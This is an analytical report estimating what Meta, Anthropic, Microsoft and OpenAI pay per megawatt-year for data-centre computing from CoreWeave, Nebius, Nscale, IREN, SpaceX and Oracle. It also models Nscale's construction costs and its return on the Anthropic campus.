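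CoreWeave's previous order from Meta was much larger. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025) reports that Meta agreed in September 2025 to buy as much as $14.2 billion of computing power. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said Meta had liked what it got under earlier contracts and that the September order would include Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 systems. The order runs until December 2031 and gave Meta an option to take more capacity into 2032. This appears to be the option that Meta exercised in 2026.

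The $14.2 billion and $21 billion totals don't seem to overlap. They add up to $35.2 billion, and Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026) gives $35 billion as CoreWeave's total for its contracts with Meta after the April announcement. That total would have been smaller if the $14.2 billion had already included the option.

CoreWeave had a backlog of about $104 billion on 30 June and added more than $25 billion of customer commitments in the first weeks of the third quarter, according to ServerNews' *CoreWeave увеличила выручку на 112 %, но по-прежнему фиксирует убытки* (2026). It is unclear from the $25 billion figure whether any of the new commitments came from Meta. Meta's known orders make up at most about a third of the June backlog, and somewhat less if CoreWeave has already delivered part of the 2025 order.

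### Estimating the megawatts from typical prices

One way to estimate the capacity is to divide the contract value by the usual price of similar capacity, using Nscale's other contracts as a benchmark. Nscale's contracts together should bring in about $18 billion a year from 1,370 megawatts. Excluding Anthropic's $7.5 billion and 460 megawatts leaves $10.5 billion a year from 910 megawatts, or about $11.5 million per megawatt-year.

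Nebius's contract with Microsoft gives nearly the same price. Nebius valued the contract at $17.4 billion through 2031 and planned to supply it from a site in Vineland, New Jersey, with a capacity of up to 300 megawatts. Microsoft would pay $11.6 million per megawatt-year if it takes the whole site for five years, and more per megawatt-year if it takes less of the site.

CoreWeave's company-wide average is a little lower, at about $10.3 million per megawatt a year. In the third quarter of 2025 it had revenue of about $1.36 billion, or $5.5 billion at an annual rate. The power of its working data centres grew from about 470 to 590 megawatts over the quarter, and the average uses the midpoint of 530. Most of the chips in those data centres were older than the ones Meta has now ordered.

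A reasonable range for Meta's contracts is $10 million to $15 million per megawatt-year. The lower end is close to CoreWeave's average in 2025. The upper end is 30% above Nscale's $11.5 million, because a megawatt of Vera Rubin machines costs more to buy than a megawatt of older ones. The 30% premium is a judgement. The benchmarks may also mix IT power with facility power, which could shift the results by another 10 to 25%.

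At those prices, Meta's $12 billion buys 800 to 1,200 megawatt-years from Nebius ($12,000 million ÷ $15 million to $12,000 million ÷ $10 million). Spread over five years, that is 160 to 240 megawatts. If each GPU needs 3.14 kilowatts, as at Nscale's West Virginia campus, Meta would get roughly 51,000 to 76,000 GPUs. If the service lasts four years, the same money buys 200 to 300 megawatts.

At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt-year, Meta's $21 billion contract with CoreWeave buys 1,400 to 2,100 megawatt-years. That is 233 to 350 megawatts over six years, or 280 to 420 megawatts over five. The table uses the same price range for the earlier contracts and the guarantee, assuming five years for Nebius and six for CoreWeave's 2025 order. The two 2025 contracts are for older chips, so their capacity is probably in the upper half of the range.

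| Contract | Value | Estimated megawatt-years | Estimated megawatts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave, September 2025 | Up to $14.2 billion | 950–1,420 | 160–240 |
| Nebius, November 2025 | $3 billion | 200–300 | 40–60 |
| Nebius, March 2026, dedicated | $12 billion | 800–1,200 | 160–240 |
| Nebius, March 2026, guarantee | $0–15 billion | 0–1,500 | 0–300 |
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | $21 billion | 1,400–2,100 | 230–420 |

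These estimates give a sense of the size of the contracts, but they can't be used to judge whether Meta got a good price. They are based on an assumed price, so dividing the contract value by the estimated megawatts just returns that price. An independent estimate has to be based on the buildings or the chips. The announcement of the Nebius deal doesn't list the sites or give the number of chips, but there is some evidence about the buildings for the CoreWeave deal.

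### Estimating the megawatts from CoreWeave's buildings

On 30 March 2026, the day before Meta signed the new order, CoreWeave arranged to borrow $8.5 billion to equip data centres. The loan is backed by Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The deal database Proximo lists four data centres for the same loan in *CoreWeave Data Center Portfolio (Dalton, Chester, Ellendale 2 and 3)*. If Meta's machines will run in those data centres, the power available there limits how much computing capacity Meta can be getting from them.

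The Ellendale buildings are the largest with a known size. The campus is in North Dakota and belongs to Applied Digital, a developer that leases it to CoreWeave. *CoreWeave Ellendale ND* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes three buildings with 400 megawatts in total. The first has 100 megawatts, and the second and third have 150 each. Applied Digital described the first 250 megawatts it leased to CoreWeave as "critical IT load", according to AIwire's *Applied Digital and CoreWeave Ink 15-Year Deal for Scalable AI and HPC* (2025). If the third building's figure is measured the same way, Ellendale 2 and 3 together provide 300 megawatts of IT power.

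Dalton, in Georgia, is much smaller. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) estimates its IT power at 28 megawatts from satellite images and company documents, although the loan could be for a different building in the same town. The main unknown is Chester's size. If it is between Dalton's 28 megawatts and the 150 of one Ellendale building, the four data centres have between 356 and 478 megawatts in total.

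These buildings may not be for Meta. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of both Ellendale and Dalton, though it marks this as speculative. Proximo names the borrower as CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, the subsidiary that tscsw connects with OpenAI's contract, but the "VII" is probably a typing error. CoreWeave (2026) named Compute Acquisition Co. VIII as the borrower in its own filing on the $8.5 billion loan, and Proximo's amount and date match that filing exactly.

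A later lease agreement also suggests that OpenAI is not the customer for at least one building. In June, Applied Digital (2026) announced a preliminary agreement to transfer CoreWeave's lease for building ELN-04, presumably at Ellendale, to a CoreWeave subsidiary. The transfer will happen only if the subsidiary gets an investment-grade credit rating. The loan backed by Meta's contracts had such a rating, while a loan backed by OpenAI and another AI company, Cohere, was expected to fall just short of one, according to tscsw. Applied Digital's condition therefore fits Meta better than OpenAI, though it would also fit Microsoft. Epoch AI may be right about the first Ellendale building, which is not part of the loan, and wrong about the other two.

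If the four buildings are for Meta, it is unclear which orders they serve. The $19 billion is $4.8 billion more than Meta's 2025 order. The difference could be the option that Meta exercised, in which case about $16 billion of the $21 billion would be for new capacity, perhaps in other buildings. If Meta pays $19 billion for all four buildings over six years, the price is $6.6 million to $8.9 million per megawatt-year. That is less than CoreWeave earned on average in 2025 with older chips, so Meta probably either uses only part of the space or has some of its newer order there too.

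At the other extreme, all $35.2 billion of Meta's 2025 and 2026 orders could be for these buildings, which would make the price $12.3 million to $16.5 million. But CoreWeave had arranged the loan before Meta signed the new order, and "at least $19 billion", Bloomberg's figure, would be a strange way to describe $35.2 billion. The price is probably between the two extremes. That range is consistent with the $10 million to $15 million assumed above, but it is too wide to narrow that estimate.

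The evidence from the buildings supports the general size of the estimates. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt-year, Meta's two orders would need about 390 to 590 megawatts over six years. The four buildings could hold most of that, and CoreWeave would have to find the rest at other sites.

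## Comparing the prices on one basis

The number of megawatts Meta is getting is unknown, but dividing its payments by Anthropic's price of $16.3 million per megawatt-year gives the break-even capacity, at which both companies would pay the same rate. Meta pays a lower rate than Anthropic only if it gets more capacity than that.

The break-even capacity for the $12 billion that Meta has firmly committed to Nebius is about 736 megawatt-years, which is 147 megawatts if the service lasts five years or 184 if it lasts four. At the 3.14 kilowatts per GPU that Nscale plans for its West Virginia campus, 147 megawatts would power about 47,000 Vera Rubin chips. The break-even capacity for Meta's $21 billion order from CoreWeave is about 1,290 megawatt-years, which is 215 megawatts over six years or 258 over five.

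These thresholds depend on Anthropic's price, which is uncertain. If Anthropic pays between $14.7 million and $20.4 million per megawatt per year, the Nebius threshold is between 118 and 163 megawatts over five years, and the CoreWeave threshold is between 172 and 238 megawatts over six. The Nebius threshold also depends on Meta's guarantee to buy unsold capacity. If the guarantee is worth $1.2 billion to Nebius, as in the invented example above, Meta is effectively paying $13.2 billion for its dedicated machines, and the threshold rises from 147 to 162 megawatts.

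### Does Meta pay less?

Meta's estimated capacity is 160 to 240 megawatts at Nebius over five years and 233 to 350 megawatts at CoreWeave over six. These estimates can't show whether Meta pays less than Anthropic, because they assume that Meta pays $10 million to $15 million per megawatt-year, which is already below Anthropic's $16.3 million. That assumption puts both ranges entirely above the break-even capacity, and it would do the same for a contract of any size.

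The size of CoreWeave's data centres gives some evidence that doesn't depend on an assumed price. At Anthropic's price, the $19 billion of Meta contracts behind CoreWeave's March loan would buy 194 megawatts for six years, far less than the 356 to 478 megawatts in the four data centres linked to that loan. If those data centres are for Meta and Meta uses most of the space, it pays CoreWeave less per megawatt than Anthropic pays Nscale.

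However, most of that $19 billion is probably for Meta's 2025 order of older chips. If the buildings also had to hold the 2026 order, the break-even capacity would be 360 megawatts. That is at the bottom of the buildings' range, so Meta would pay about the same as Anthropic or somewhat less. If CoreWeave serves part of the 2026 order from other sites, the buildings' capacity is almost no use for estimating that order's price.

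There is no comparable evidence for Nebius. Its announcements would fit a contract for 130 megawatts, under which Meta would pay $18.5 million per megawatt-year, or one for 200 megawatts, under which it would pay $12.0 million. Meta probably pays CoreWeave less for its 2025 capacity than Anthropic pays Nscale, but it is unknown whether Meta got a better price than Anthropic for Vera Rubin machines.

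### What Nscale's other customers pay

Nscale's other contracts make a better comparison because the same company reports both the dollars and the megawatts. Without Anthropic, Nscale's totals for 31 August are $58.8 billion and 910 megawatts. Over the average term of 5.7 years, that is $11.3 million per megawatt-year, a more exact figure than the rough $11.5 million used above to estimate Meta's megawatts.

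The 5.7-year average includes Anthropic's six-year contract, so the other contracts must average about 5.5 years. Using that length raises their price to $11.8 million. Anthropic therefore pays roughly 40% more than Nscale's other customers on average.

The least reliable input is the average term, which comes from investor documents that The Energy Mag describes as illustrative. But only a large error would remove the gap. The other customers would pay Anthropic's price only if their contracts averaged less than four years, and SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft's 2025 contract for capacity in Norway runs for five.

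The total had grown since August to $105.8 billion by mid-November (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). If Nscale had added no megawatts in that time, the other customers' price would be $11.8 million even with the 5.7-year term.

About three quarters of the $58.8 billion comes from Microsoft, so this is mainly a comparison between Anthropic and Microsoft. One large Microsoft order allows a rough check. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) reports that Nscale agreed in October 2025 to supply about 200,000 GPUs at four data centres for up to $24 billion. Assuming a five-year term and 2.2 to 2.6 kilowatts per GPU, Microsoft pays $9 million to $11 million per megawatt-year, close to the average for Nscale's other contracts.

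### Contracts that give both dollars and megawatts

Microsoft's contract with IREN, another former Bitcoin miner, is one of the few whose price per megawatt-year can be calculated from a single announcement. In November 2025 IREN announced that Microsoft would pay $9.7 billion over five years for Nvidia GB300 systems at its campus in Childress, Texas. IREN planned to house them in new buildings with 200 megawatts of IT power. Over five years that is 1,000 megawatt-years, so the price is $9.7 million per megawatt-year.

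Microsoft also agreed to pay IREN a fifth of the total in advance. Suppose it pays a year before the service begins and IREN deducts the money evenly from later bills. At an 8% interest rate, the contract is then worth as much to IREN as one without prepayment at about $10.3 million per megawatt-year. Anthropic's price is still nearly 60% higher, and the difference is larger if its 460 megawatts include cooling.

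OpenAI's contract with Oracle is much bigger. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, starting in 2027. They had earlier announced 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. If all of it were available for the full five years, OpenAI would pay about $13.3 million per megawatt-year. Oracle is very unlikely to switch on all 4.5 gigawatts at once, so the real price is higher unless each block has its own five-year term.

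Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is easy to misprice. Anthropic gets to use all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 300 megawatts and about 220,000 GPUs, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). Later in May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic later agreed to pay Nscale.

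The passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Anthropic's payments cover capacity at Colossus II, SpaceX's newer and larger site, as well as at Colossus 1. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* mistakenly links the whole $45 billion to Colossus 1. Dividing $15 billion a year by that site's 300 megawatts gives $50 million per megawatt-year, three times Nscale's price. It would also mean that Anthropic pays $7.80 per GPU-hour at a site where some of the chips are H100s from 2022, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

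SpaceX's results for the third quarter of 2026 allow a better estimate, or at least a minimum. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a customer Bloomberg identified as Anthropic paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in those three months. That is about $20 billion a year. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of the quarter, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic had used all of it, the price would have been $11.8 million per megawatt-year.

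Anthropic cannot have used all of SpaceX's capacity, because SpaceX trains its own Grok models on the same sites. Anthropic would need at least 1,230 megawatts, or 72% of that capacity, to pay SpaceX no more per megawatt than it will pay Nscale. That share is possible but seems high, so SpaceX probably charges more than Nscale.

The two $45 billion contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the original SpaceX agreement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, 180 days would cost about $7.5 billion, the same as one year of the Nscale contract. The SpaceX agreements have since grown. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (凤凰网, 2026) reported a maximum of $84.5 billion in September, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini,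 2026) gives $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic or SpaceX can still leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

Most of Anthropic's other contracts cannot be priced per megawatt. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in August to pay the start-up Volta $10 billion over six years, but does not give the capacity. The break-even capacity for the Volta contract is 102 megawatts. Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft includes $30 billion and "up to one gigawatt", but the gigawatt is additional capacity that the $30 billion does not pay for.

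The table lists the contracts in order of signing. A price marked "at least" is the price if the customer uses the whole capacity of a site or company for the whole period.

| Contract | Signed | Chips | Service starts | Price per megawatt-year | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Oracle | 2025 | Not specified | 2027 | At least $13.3 million | Weak: value and term from press reports |
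| Microsoft and Nebius | September 2025 | Blackwell | 2025–2026 | At least $11.6 million | Medium: value announced, but megawatts are the site's maximum |
| Microsoft and IREN | November 2025 | Blackwell (GB300) | 2026 | $9.7 million | Good: all figures announced, IT power |
| Nscale's other contracts | Mostly since late 2025 | Mixed, mostly Vera Rubin | Some running, others from late 2027 | $11.3–11.8 million | Medium: totals from a securities filing, term from investor documents |
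| Meta and Nebius | March 2026 | Vera Rubin | Early 2027 | Unknown; $16.3 million at 147 megawatts | No megawatts |
| Meta and CoreWeave | March 2026 | Partly Vera Rubin | Probably December 2026 or 2027 | Unknown; $16.3 million at 215–258 megawatts | No megawatts |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | May 2026, later extended | H100 to Blackwell | May 2026 | At least $11.8 million | Weak: payments from a filing, customer named by the press, share of capacity unknown |
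| Anthropic and Nscale | August 2026 | Vera Rubin | Late 2027 or early 2028 | $16.3 million | Medium: value from a filing, megawatts and term from the press |

### Newer chips do not explain the gap

Anthropic's newer chips cost more per megawatt than the Blackwell systems IREN supplies, which may account for part of the difference between Anthropic's higher price and IREN's. Newer chips are a much weaker explanation for the difference from Nscale's other contracts, because most of that capacity is also for Vera Rubin chips.

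Dina (2026) reported in *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* that Nscale's contracts already included 194,000 Vera Rubin chips in early August, before Anthropic signed. At 3.14 kilowatts each, those chips would use about 609 of the 831 megawatts then under contract, or 73%. The remaining power works out to 2.3 kilowatts for each of the older chips, close to the 2.2 kilowatts per chip at the sites Nscale already runs.

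Those contracts were worth about $51 billion, or $8.9 billion a year over 5.7 years. Even if the older chips were free, the Vera Rubin capacity would have averaged only $14.7 million per megawatt-year. If the older chips cost $10 million per megawatt-year, close to IREN's price, the Vera Rubin capacity cost about $11 million. Nscale's earlier customers therefore seem to pay about a third less than Anthropic for the same chips.

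One reason could be that Microsoft agreed its prices before it knew which chips it would get. The Energy Mag reported that Microsoft's October 2025 order was for GB300 chips, including about 104,000 at a campus in Texas. In August 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a loan to pay for both GB300 and Vera Rubin systems at its Ward County campus in Texas. If this is the same campus and Microsoft kept its original price per megawatt, Microsoft got some of the newer Vera Rubin chips at 2025 prices. Neither company has confirmed this.

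The same figures weaken an assumption behind the estimates of Meta's megawatts. The upper price of $15 million is Nscale's average plus 30%, an increase meant to reflect the higher cost per megawatt of Vera Rubin chips, but most of the capacity included in that average already uses those chips.

The GPU counts also indicate that Nscale probably uses the same kind of megawatt in all its contracts, though other suppliers may not. If it had quoted its earlier contracts in facility power and Anthropic's in IT power, with a ratio of 1.25, the 194,000 Vera Rubin chips would need about 761 megawatts. That would leave 0.7 kilowatts for each older chip and its share of the cooling, which is less than a single Blackwell GPU draws by itself.

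### Start date, length and size

Customers usually pay extra for capacity they can use immediately. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it described in its amended prospectus as costing "significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A high SpaceX price is consistent with this, since SpaceX could deliver within weeks and either side could soon leave the agreement. It is impossible to tell how much Anthropic pays for the early start and how much for the short commitment.

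The start date doesn't explain the price of Anthropic's Nscale contract, because Anthropic has to wait until late 2027 or 2028. Microsoft has to wait about as long for more than 66,000 Vera Rubin chips, which are part of Nscale's cheaper contracts and will go to a site in Portugal from late 2027.

Anthropic's contract is slightly longer than Nscale's average, which should have made its price lower. A supplier with six years of guaranteed payments has longer to recover the cost of the chips than one with five.

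Order size doesn't explain much either. Microsoft's agreements with Nscale are worth $43.8 billion, almost the same as Anthropic's, yet Microsoft appears to pay far less per megawatt-year. Anthropic gets all of its capacity at one campus while Microsoft's is spread over several sites, and a single large block may be harder to find. IDC thought this was one reason Anthropic chose SpaceX over several neoclouds. But what the single block is worth can't be measured without a price for a smaller Anthropic order at the same campus.

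### On-site power and what the price includes

The power plant at the West Virginia campus adds a cost that a supplier connected to the public grid does not have. Nscale plans up to 2 gigawatts of power for 1.35 gigawatts of computing, or about 1.5 megawatts of generation for each contracted megawatt. Gas plants cost very roughly $2 million to $3 million per megawatt to build. Even if Anthropic's payments had to cover the whole plant in six years, with 10% interest, that would add $0.7 million to $1.0 million per megawatt-year. This is much less than the price gap between Anthropic and Nscale's other customers, which is about $4.8 million.

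A power plant also lasts for decades, so Anthropic should not have to pay for all of it. On-site generation could still be valuable because it lets Nscale open the campus years earlier than a grid connection might. Anthropic may be willing to pay more for an earlier opening, but that premium would reflect the scarcity of power rather than the cost of the plant.

Differences in what the prices include are probably small too. If Nscale's other customers pay for their own electricity and Anthropic does not, adding electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise the other customers' price by about $0.7 million per megawatt per year. A difference in who buys the chips would be large enough to close the price gap, but Nscale probably supplies them for these contracts, since it includes the GPUs in its own totals.

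### Scarcity or credit

The remaining explanations are that computing became scarcer during 2026 and that Anthropic is a riskier customer than Microsoft. Nscale's other August contracts provide some evidence of scarcity. Excluding Anthropic's contract, Nscale's contracts grew by $7.8 billion and 79 megawatts during August, or about $99 million per megawatt over the life of the contracts. That is close to the $97 million per megawatt Anthropic pays and well above the $61 million average for contracts from before August.

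Nscale's other new customers seem to have paid about as much as Anthropic. The $7.8 billion and 79 megawatts are small differences between large rounded numbers, so the true price could be from about $82 million to $120 million per megawatt. Even the lowest price is a third above the earlier average, though longer contracts could explain part of the increase. The IREN price from 2025 is also consistent with rising prices. The Oracle, Nebius and SpaceX prices are only minimums, so they can't confirm a trend.

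Nscale's new customers in August were AI developers, according to The Energy Mag, so they were probably also riskier than Microsoft. One was Figure AI, the robot maker. Deutscher reports that Nscale took a stake in Figure AI as part of that deal, which could have raised the quoted price if some of the investment comes back to Nscale as rent. Nearly all the cheaper contracts were therefore signed earlier and with a safer customer, so the effects of date and customer risk on price can't be separated.

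Higher interest costs would explain only part of the gap. Nscale needs at least $30 billion more for the Anthropic campus, according to Dina. If lenders charged three percentage points more because the customer is Anthropic, the extra interest would be $900 million in the first year, or about $2 million per megawatt. It would fall as Nscale repaid the loan, averaging about $1 million per megawatt a year over six years. Nscale's shareholders may also want a higher return for the same risk, which would add to the extra cost.

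Scarcity could mean a shortage of power, chips or finished buildings. Any of these would raise prices for customers who signed later, so the dates in the table can't show which shortage matters most.

Meta's contracts could help explain Anthropic's price because Meta is a safe customer that bought Vera Rubin capacity before August. If Nebius disclosed that Meta's $12 billion pays for only about 150 megawatts, Meta would be paying nearly as much per megawatt-year as Anthropic, and Anthropic's credit would be a poor explanation for its price. If the capacity were 220 megawatts, Meta would be paying about $11 million per megawatt-year. Its price could then be lower than Anthropic's because Meta is a safer customer or because it signed five months earlier.

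## What the price has to pay for

Anthropic will pay Nscale up to about $97 million over six years for each of its 460 megawatts. Nscale has to use that money to cover the chips, the building, the power plant, the running of the site and payments to its lenders. Whether anything is left for shareholders depends largely on the cost of building the campus, and the two published figures for that cost differ by about a quarter.

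### What a megawatt costs to build

The plan for all three buildings at the Monarch campus would cost $71 billion, including $47 billion for AI processors, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). The Next Web notes that the total includes the on-site power plant. For 1,350 megawatts, the cost averages $52.6 million per megawatt, with $34.8 million for chips and $17.8 million for everything else.

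The $47 billion works out to about $109,000 for each of the roughly 430,000 GPUs planned for the campus, or $7.9 million per rack. That is probably more than the GPUs alone would cost, so the figure seems to cover complete racks, including ordinary processors and memory. It is unclear whether it also covers the network between the racks. At Anthropic's price, each GPU brings in about $51,000 a year, so the rent adds up to that $109,000 in a little over two years. Most of the remaining rent goes towards other costs.

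The power plant is a fairly small part of the total. At the rough price used above, $2 million to $3 million per megawatt of generation, 2 gigawatts would cost $4 billion to $6 billion, or $3.0 million to $4.4 million per megawatt of computing. That leaves about $13 million to $15 million per megawatt of computing for the building, cooling, electrical equipment and land, and perhaps the network.

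These costs look normal compared with those of other data centres that Anthropic will use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five projects whose owners have borrowed $15.2 billion in total to build 1,428 megawatts of IT capacity. The loans average $10.6 million per megawatt, ranging from $7.7 million at Abernathy to $13.3 million at River Bend and Meridian Arc. Developers usually add some of their own money, so the buildings cost more than the loans.

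Anthropic will fill those buildings with Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 gigawatt of them, or slightly less than $34.5 million per megawatt. That is almost the same as the $34.8 million per megawatt in the Monarch plan, though that plan is for Nvidia's chips.

### Why the November figure is higher

Nscale's November filing gives a higher cost. Nscale needs at least $30 billion more for the Anthropic project, as Dina reported, which is $65.2 million per megawatt if the money is for 460 megawatts. At the planning cost of $52.6 million per megawatt, the same capacity would cost $24.2 billion, or $5.8 billion less, and the $30 billion excludes what Nscale has already spent.

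Part of the gap could come from building the first of three data centres on an empty site. Nscale needs roads, gas pipes and much of the power plant before it can open any building. If the Anthropic project's budget had to cover the whole 2-gigawatt plant instead of a third of it, the project's cost would rise by roughly $2.7 billion to $4.0 billion. Nscale could recover some of that later from the customers in the other two buildings.

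The two figures may also measure different things. A construction budget normally covers equipment and labour, while the money a company needs to raise must also cover fees, reserves and the interest it owes before the customer starts paying. If Nscale borrowed $24.2 billion evenly over 18 months at 8%, it would owe about $1.5 billion in interest by the time the building opened.

More expensive chips are another possible cause. To explain the whole gap, they would have to cost about $47 million per megawatt, 36% more than in the Monarch plan, assuming everything else still costs $17.8 million per megawatt.

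The Monarch plan may use older prices. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that a gigawatt of AI capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. The plan's $52.6 million and $34.8 million per megawatt closely match those figures, which Huang gave when Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin.

The $30 billion is the better figure for Anthropic's building because it is newer, applies to this project and comes from a securities filing. It is still a minimum, and Nscale has not published how much of it is for chips.

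### Running costs and interest

Monarch will run on its own gas-fired power from late 2027, according to *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026). Pricing its electricity at the 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that industrial customers pay would count the power plant twice, because a utility's price already includes the cost of its power stations. The plant's running cost is mainly fuel. A gas plant burns very roughly 7 to 10 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour, which costs 2 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour if gas is at $3 to $4 per million BTU. With upkeep and some extra power for cooling, electricity would cost around $0.3 million to $0.5 million per megawatt-year.

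Staff cost even less. Channel Insider reports 645 permanent on-site jobs for the full campus. If each costs Nscale $150,000 a year, the total is about $97 million, or $0.07 million per megawatt. That is less than half a percent of Anthropic's price.

Interest is a much larger expense. If Nscale borrowed the full $65.2 million per megawatt at 8%, it would owe $5.2 million in interest in the first year. If it repaid the loan in equal instalments over six years, interest would average about $3.2 million a year.

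| Cost | Per megawatt | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and racks | $34.8 million, once | Monarch plan |
| Building, cooling, land and perhaps network | $13–15 million, once | Monarch plan, less the power plant |
| Power plant | $3.0–4.4 million, once | 2 gigawatts at $2–3 million per megawatt |
| Fuel and upkeep of the plant | $0.3–0.5 million a year | Rough gas prices |
| On-site staff | $0.07 million a year | 645 jobs at an assumed $150,000 |
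| Interest | $2.6–3.2 million a year on average | Whole cost borrowed at 8%, repaid over six years |

### The return on $30 billion

Nscale has given investors illustrative figures of about $18.1 billion in annual revenue and about $13.6 billion in adjusted earnings once all its contracts are running, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). That works out to a margin of 75%.

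Those adjusted earnings almost certainly leave out depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing value. The illustration allows only $4.5 billion for annual costs. At $109,000 each, Nscale's 461,000 GPUs would cost about $50 billion, or more than $8 billion a year over six years. Older chips are cheaper, but not by enough to bring annual costs down to $4.5 billion.

If the Anthropic contract has the same margin, the calculation is short:

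annual cash = $7.43 billion × 0.75 = about $5.6 billion

cash over six years = about $33.5 billion

Nscale would spend $30 billion and get back $33.5 billion over six years, or about $5.6 billion a year. That is a return of about 3.3% a year, the interest rate at which a $30 billion savings account could make the same payments before it was empty. US government bonds have paid more than that in recent years with far less risk.

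The 3.3% return is calculated as if the chips, building and power plant will be worth nothing when the contract ends. Any value they still have then, called their residual value, would raise the return. Discounted at 8% a year, the six payments are worth $25.8 billion at the start, $4.2 billion less than Nscale spent. For Nscale to earn 8%, the residual value has to cover that shortfall six years later, when it will have grown at 8% a year to about $6.6 billion, or 22% of the assets' original cost.

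The calculation assumes that Nscale spends all the money on one day and receives each year's cash at one-year intervals after that. In practice, Nscale will spend the money before the building opens and collect payments throughout each year. If the average dollar is spent six months before the service starts and each year's cash arrives at mid-year on average, the gaps between spending and receipts are the same as in the calculation, and so is the return.

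This estimate leaves out the money Nscale has already spent on the site and any tax it may owe. It also leaves out the cost of replacing chips that fail outside their warranty, unless the 25% for running costs covers that. However, any money Anthropic pays in advance would reduce the amount Nscale has to raise.

### Changing the assumptions

The 75% margin may be too low for this site. Fuel and on-site staff cost less than 4% of Anthropic's price, but running costs in the illustration total 25%, or about $4 million per megawatt-year. Insurance, property tax, spare parts, software and head-office staff account for some of the difference. Rent probably accounts for much of the rest, since Nscale leases some of its data centres and US accounting rules usually treat that rent as an operating cost. Nscale will own the building at Monarch, and the $30 billion already includes its cost. A margin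 of 85% might be closer and would raise the return to about 7%.

There are also reasons to expect a lower margin. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's cost of revenue, excluding depreciation, was $189.6 million on revenue of $140.6 million, according to Rijo. Its margin was negative even before it paid for product development. A company that is opening many sites has to pay staff and rent before customers start paying, so these figures are a poor guide to the margin at a finished site. But Nscale has yet to achieve anything like a 75% margin. CoreWeave, which has been running large clusters for longer, reported adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of about 61% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

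The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives what the assets must be worth at the end for Nscale to earn 8% a year.

| Case | Return with no residual value | Residual value needed for 8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base: $30 billion cost, 75% margin | 3.3% | $6.6 billion |
| Planning cost of $24.2 billion | 10.2% | None |
| 85% margin | 7.1% | $1.3 billion |
| 60% margin | −3.2% | $14.9 billion |
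| Construction costs 10% more, $33 billion | 0.4% | $11.4 billion |
| Payments start a year late | 2.5% | $10.4 billion |

A 10% cost overrun would eliminate almost all of Nscale's return before residual value. The expected gain is only $3.5 billion, and Nscale cannot pass the extra cost to Anthropic if the price is fixed.

The delay reduces the return less than the overrun does because Nscale still collects six full years of payments. But Nscale has $30 billion tied up for another year, which costs $2.4 billion at 8%. The calculation also depends on Anthropic keeping the contract and Nscale paying no penalties, and it leaves out the cost of idle staff during the delay.

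Borrowing makes the residual value even more important to shareholders. Suppose lenders provide $24 billion at 8%, repaid in equal instalments over six years, and shareholders provide the other $6 billion. The lenders get about $5.2 billion a year, which leaves shareholders $0.4 billion a year. That adds up to only $2.4 billion of the $6 billion they put in, so nearly all of their return has to come from the assets they own free of debt at the end. If they want 15% a year, those assets must be worth about $10.4 billion.

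### What is left after six years

A data centre building and a gas power plant can last for decades. If they lose value evenly over 30 years, they will still be worth 80% of their cost when the contract ends. At the Monarch plan's $17.8 million per megawatt, everything except the chips would cost $8.2 billion for the Anthropic building, and 80% of that is about $6.5 billion. That is almost exactly the residual value Nscale needs for an 8% return, so it could earn roughly that return even if the chips were worthless by then.

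The lengths of other contracts support the idea that buildings keep their value longer than chips. Anthropic leases the TPU racks for five years, according to Epoch AI. The building lease at Lake Mariner, one of the sites for the racks, runs for ten years, and the tenant can extend it twice, by five years each time. Channel Insider also lists a 20-year, $9.1 billion agreement between Anthropic and Riot Platforms, another Bitcoin miner, as a compute deal. Few customers would want the same chips for 20 years, which suggests that Anthropic is mostly paying for a building and power.

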